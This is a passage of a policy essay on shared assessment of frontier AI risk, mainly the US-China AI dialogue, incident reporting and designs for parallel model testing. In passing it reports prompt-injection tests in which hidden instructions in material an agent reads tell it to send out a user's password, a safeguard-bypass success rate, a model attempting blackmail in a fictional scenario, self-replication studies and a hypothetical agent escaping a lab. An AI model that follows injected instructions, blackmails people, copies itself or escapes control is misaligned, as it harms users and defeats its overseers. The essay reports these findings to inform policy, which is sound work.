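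A published assessment is legally safer because each company can read it and decide separately what to do. New laws may also make assessments compulsory. The Center for American Progress reports that Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Companies there will no longer be able to refuse an audit, but auditors will still need a standard to apply. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods of assessing risk without defining them, and that experts do not agree on what those methods are. Apollo Research (2026) warns that laws in Europe, California and New York could fail in their purpose if evaluators lack the access to check companies' claims about keeping control of their models.

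None of these arrangements obliges one company to act on a finding about another. Altman quickly matched Amodei's pledge, but he was responding to a promise and public pressure, not to an assessment that Anthropic's models were dangerous. If METR finds serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, Anthropic will be free to ignore the finding or treat it as evidence that its own methods are better.

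Evaluators might do more for cooperation by monitoring companies than by estimating the danger. In the race-or-restrain example, a state that accepts the danger still races if it expects its rival to. An evaluator with access to training records could tell each company whether the other had slowed down. METR is well placed to do this because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would need comparable access at each and the right to report what it found. The companies would also have to agree on a limit for METR to check.

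## Shared assessment between the United States and China

No assessor has inside access to AI companies in both the United States and China. The two governments have not announced a jointly commissioned assessment of AI risk, and there is no sign that one exists. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. American and Chinese experts separately tested each other's models, and each government had reasons to discount the other side's results.

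### What the governments have agreed

The United States and China held formal talks on AI risk in May 2024, and later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then had no formal discussions of AI risk for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue. China did not say in its announcement what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors" and could begin within four to eight weeks.

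Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI in May, as Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Talks on AI began in September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round as part of trade talks in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

Xi visited Washington later that month. The Chinese release, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists a communication channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House text does not specify which incidents justify using the channel, what each side would have to share or when the channel would open. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue",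 while the Chinese release calls them an AI dialogue.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". No other official statement comes as close to a shared assessment. But it was one official's expectation, and it concerned methods, which each country could describe without showing the other any test results.

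Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

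Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

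It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November. By early December, neither appears to have announced that it had happened or published any result. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How each country tests the other's models

CAISI, the US government's testing institute, runs the main American tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. To measure how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent, testers gave agents ordinary tasks and hid instructions, such as an order to send out a user's password, in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as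 likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Beijing has several reasons to discount these findings. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the rules that keep advanced chips out of China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, so a Chinese reader could easily dismiss all of it as propaganda.

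However, anyone with enough computing power can check the security results without relying on CAISI, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chinese testers could have run similar tests and challenged the 94% figure with their own measurement.

The most detailed Chinese counterpart is a report that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with government backing, first published in July 2025. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models together and sorted them into three zones. A model in the green zone is safe for routine use, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released further. None of the models reached the red zone. The findings can be set beside what Western developers were reporting at about the same time:

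| Danger | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Western developers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone | Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that new models would help novices, and added safeguards |
| **Hacking** | No model in the yellow zone | OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below its "High" level |
| **Persuasion** | Most models in the yellow zone | OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion among its most severe risks |
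| **Deception of developers** | Most models in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow | Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario |

The two sides largely agreed about weapons and hacking. On biology, both reported uncertainty that neither had the evidence to resolve, so their agreement could justify precautions in both countries but could not show how great the danger was. They differed on persuasion because their priorities differed, not because OpenAI had tested for the same thing and found it harmless.

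These results are also more than a year old, and Chinese testers have since found it harder to keep up with the most advanced American models. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was so much better at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations. American testers can download the weights of leading Chinese models, remove their tendency to refuse and run them as often as they like. Chinese testers can reach most leading American models only through the companies' own services, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer in China. An American official can therefore object that Chinese findings about American models rest on limited access, even though American companies impose the limits.

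Without access, Chinese experts have to rely on what others publish. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), an influential Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on relations with the United States on the first day of Trump's May visit. According to aisafetychina, the essay cited the International AI Safety Report on how fast AI was advancing and gave Mythos as an example. The essay also warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the response.

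This shows that a shared assessment has reached people close to the Chinese government. It may not have changed their minds, because the conclusion also gives China equal standing with the United States, which Beijing wants anyway.

### Why the testers need a common vocabulary

A Chinese study and a British study from 2025 show how careful testers can seem to contradict each other. In March, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves without human help. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

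The studies measured different things. The Fudan researchers put each system on a computer that already held its model files and checked whether it could start a second working copy. The British institute also tested whether a model could get hold of its files, obtain computing power and keep a copy running. Models managed several of these steps but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks. A minister who read only the headlines would have thought one of the teams was wrong.

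Liu Chong of CICIR has proposed a common vocabulary of risk, which would help prevent such misunderstandings. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has likewise suggested talks on terminology and risk frameworks. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), lists this as the first subject the November round could take up. The governments would have to decide what counts as a major risk and which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. The article draws partly on a conversation with people involved in the Chinese negotiations, but it is not an agreed agenda.

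A shared vocabulary would require few resources and reveal almost nothing secret, but its definitions could become contentious once obligations depended on them. If the governments agreed to report every "serious loss of control", each would prefer a definition that excluded its own companies' accidents, much as Egypt and Ethiopia each wanted a baseline that favoured them.

### Incidents and who would report them

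The incident channel needs this kind of definition before anyone can use it. Yuyuan Tantian suggests settling which events the governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

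The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a standing dialogue on incidents. Unlike a hotline, regular meetings would let officials review past accidents calmly and compare their causes. With enough cases, they would have the start of a shared record of how AI systems fail.

Whether governments would report honestly depends partly on the chance of being found out. Xiao warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company in country A and damages a hospital's computers in country B. To use invented numbers, A would lose 10 units through embarrassment and compensation if it reported the accident. If A said nothing and B traced the damage, B would treat it as an attack and A would lose 100. A does better to report if the chance of being traced is above 10%.

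If an agent escapes inside A's own laboratory and harms nobody abroad, B will probably never hear of it, so A has little reason to report it. Yet B's companies may be about to make the same mistake, and might learn more from that case than from a dramatic attack. A channel built for emergencies would therefore miss much of the evidence an assessor needs. Getting A to report such cases would require something like the protection American pilots get when they admit a near miss.

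### Testing in parallel

Under other proposals, each country would test its own models with shared methods, so that neither has to hand over weights. Xiao suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes exchanging methods for evaluating models and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She would limit cooperation to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and loss of control.

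Nobody has published an official design. One way of putting the pieces together would be an exchange about hacking ability in seven steps:

| Step | What the United States would reveal | What China would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Agree on a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and on a scoring rule** | What it considers dangerous | What it considers dangerous |
| **2. Both test the same downloadable model and compare scores** | How skilled its testers are | How skilled its testers are |
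| **3. Each chooses an unreleased model and hands over its digital fingerprint** | That an American company has a model worth testing | That a Chinese company has one |
| **4. Each gives the other 100 new test tasks** | Some of what its experts know about hacking | Some of what its experts know about hacking |
| **5. Each runs the tasks on its own model at home** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **6. Both announce at the same moment whether their model scored low, medium or high** | Roughly how capable its best models are | Roughly how far behind or ahead it is |
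| **7. After release, each repeats the test on the other's model** | A version of the model without its usual filters | Little, if the company has published the weights |

The second step would catch disagreements over method before they could damage trust. Suppose the model scores 48% on 100 practice tasks when the American testers run them and 31% when the Chinese testers do. Chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 14 points, so one team has probably given the model better tools or counted partial successes that the other rejects. The teams can look for the cause together, because the model belongs to neither government and both have every record of the test.

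The order of the third and fourth steps also matters, because a company that saw the tasks first could train a model to fail them before its government handed over the fingerprint.

A government could still cheat by choosing a weaker model than its best one, or by running the test half-heartedly to hide what the model can do. The last step would expose some of this, but only for models that a company eventually releases. Models that a company keeps for its own use might be more dangerous, and nobody outside would check them.

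The check would also be uneven. The United States could examine a published Chinese model on its own computers, while China would need an American company's permission to examine a closed one. A third country's testing institute could do the final step for both countries' models, using a sealed computer on each company's premises. This would add a third party, which the proposals for parallel testing lack. Singapore is a plausible candidate because researchers from American and Chinese companies worked together on its 2026 list of research priorities.

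Even a successful exchange would not oblige either government to do anything. If both models scored high, each government could conclude that the other was a serious rival. Neither has offered to agree on a trigger for action, which might require both countries to delay releasing a model after any high score until their experts had met.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* favours starting with research on verification and shared protocols, because it exposes fewer secrets than work on a model's abilities. This research would be easier to begin, but the governments would learn little from it about how dangerous current systems are. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) instead suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each country could put such duties into its own law without testing anyone else's models.

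### Tests reveal strength as well as danger

A high score on a hacking test is both a warning about safety and a measure of how capable the model is as a weapon. If the United States told China that an unreleased model could break into most company networks, China would learn that the danger was greater than it had thought, that such a model was possible, and that it needed one of its own.

The race-or-restrain example shows how these effects work against each other. When the risk of disaster is 8% and the advantage at stake is 4, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. Suppose an American disclosure raises China's estimate of the risk to 10% but also raises the advantage at stake to 6. China would then need to be 60% sure of American restraint, so the disclosure has made a race more likely. If it instead raised the estimated risk to 20%, with the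 advantage still at 6, China would need to be only 30% sure. The disclosure helps only if it raises the estimated risk by a larger proportion than it raises the advantage at stake.

Test records could also help a rival build a better model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training their models on answers obtained from Claude through fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges.

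That figure suggests that an ordinary test would leak little in this way, because a test with 2,000 questions is 8,000 times smaller. Detailed logs of a successful attack are more worrying, but each country could keep its logs to itself by reporting only low, medium or high. That would also hide the reasons for the score, so the countries would have little to examine together if they disagreed about a result. American companies already publish many test scores when they release a model, so sharing scores would mostly add an early look at unreleased models.

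### The leader has more to lose

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's argument that American laboratories need to keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks. If he is right, anything that helps China catch up makes Americans less safe, even if the exchange is fair. China would learn about systems more advanced than its own, while the United States would learn about systems it could mostly download a few months later. Even sharing good test methods would help China, because engineers improve a model faster when they can measure its weaknesses.

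This is a strong argument against showing China unreleased American models, but a weaker one against sharing testing methods. Bessent said in May that he worried powerful models would reach non-state actors, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If better tests led a Chinese developer to find a dangerous ability before releasing a model, Americans would benefit too, and the United States would have shared only the tests.

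The exchange Bessent described in November could therefore suit the leader well. But Chinese companies might not delay a release after a bad result. They compete with each other as well as with American companies, and would need a reason to believe that their domestic rivals would also wait.

### Chip controls and trust

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On 12 November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while limiting high-tech exports to China.

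The controls strain relations and also give China a reason to misreport. The department that writes them also runs CAISI. If a Chinese model scored high on a dangerous task, American officials could cite the result to justify tighter controls. China would therefore prefer a low score, so American testers would have reason to doubt a low score. The Atomic Energy Commission's dual role caused similar suspicion in the talks of 1958 and 1959.

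The dialogue has survived so far. According to the Chinese account, Trump and Xi pledged in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI despite the new rules. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough and that Beijing was considering retaliation. Because the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, either side could also suspend the AI talks to gain an advantage on tariffs or rare earths. Handing the technical work to a separate body of testers would partly protect it.

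Rivals can exchange data despite mistrust. The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, while they were still military rivals. But those measurements supported an existing treaty, and the American and Chinese governments have no AI treaty for better evidence to support.

### Rules that Washington will accept

Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration had already voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should reveal anything to help produce a shared finding when the United States opposes turning it into international rules.

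Trump's public position on AI limits has changed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes American officials discussing limits in September while Trump publicly rejected them. Two months later, he announced joint guardrails himself. He may object more to international bodies than to rules he has negotiated with Xi. An exchange between two testing institutes would give no authority to the United Nations, and either government could leave it.

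A purely bilateral deal might not satisfy China. Cai argues that AI governance must include the Global South and not be limited to a few powerful countries. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a voice. Cai adds that China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessments or rules that the United States had defined alone, which rules out just adopting CAISI's tests. The two institutes could instead write the methods together and publish those that would not help an attacker. Other countries could then use the published methods without any international body gaining power over American companies.
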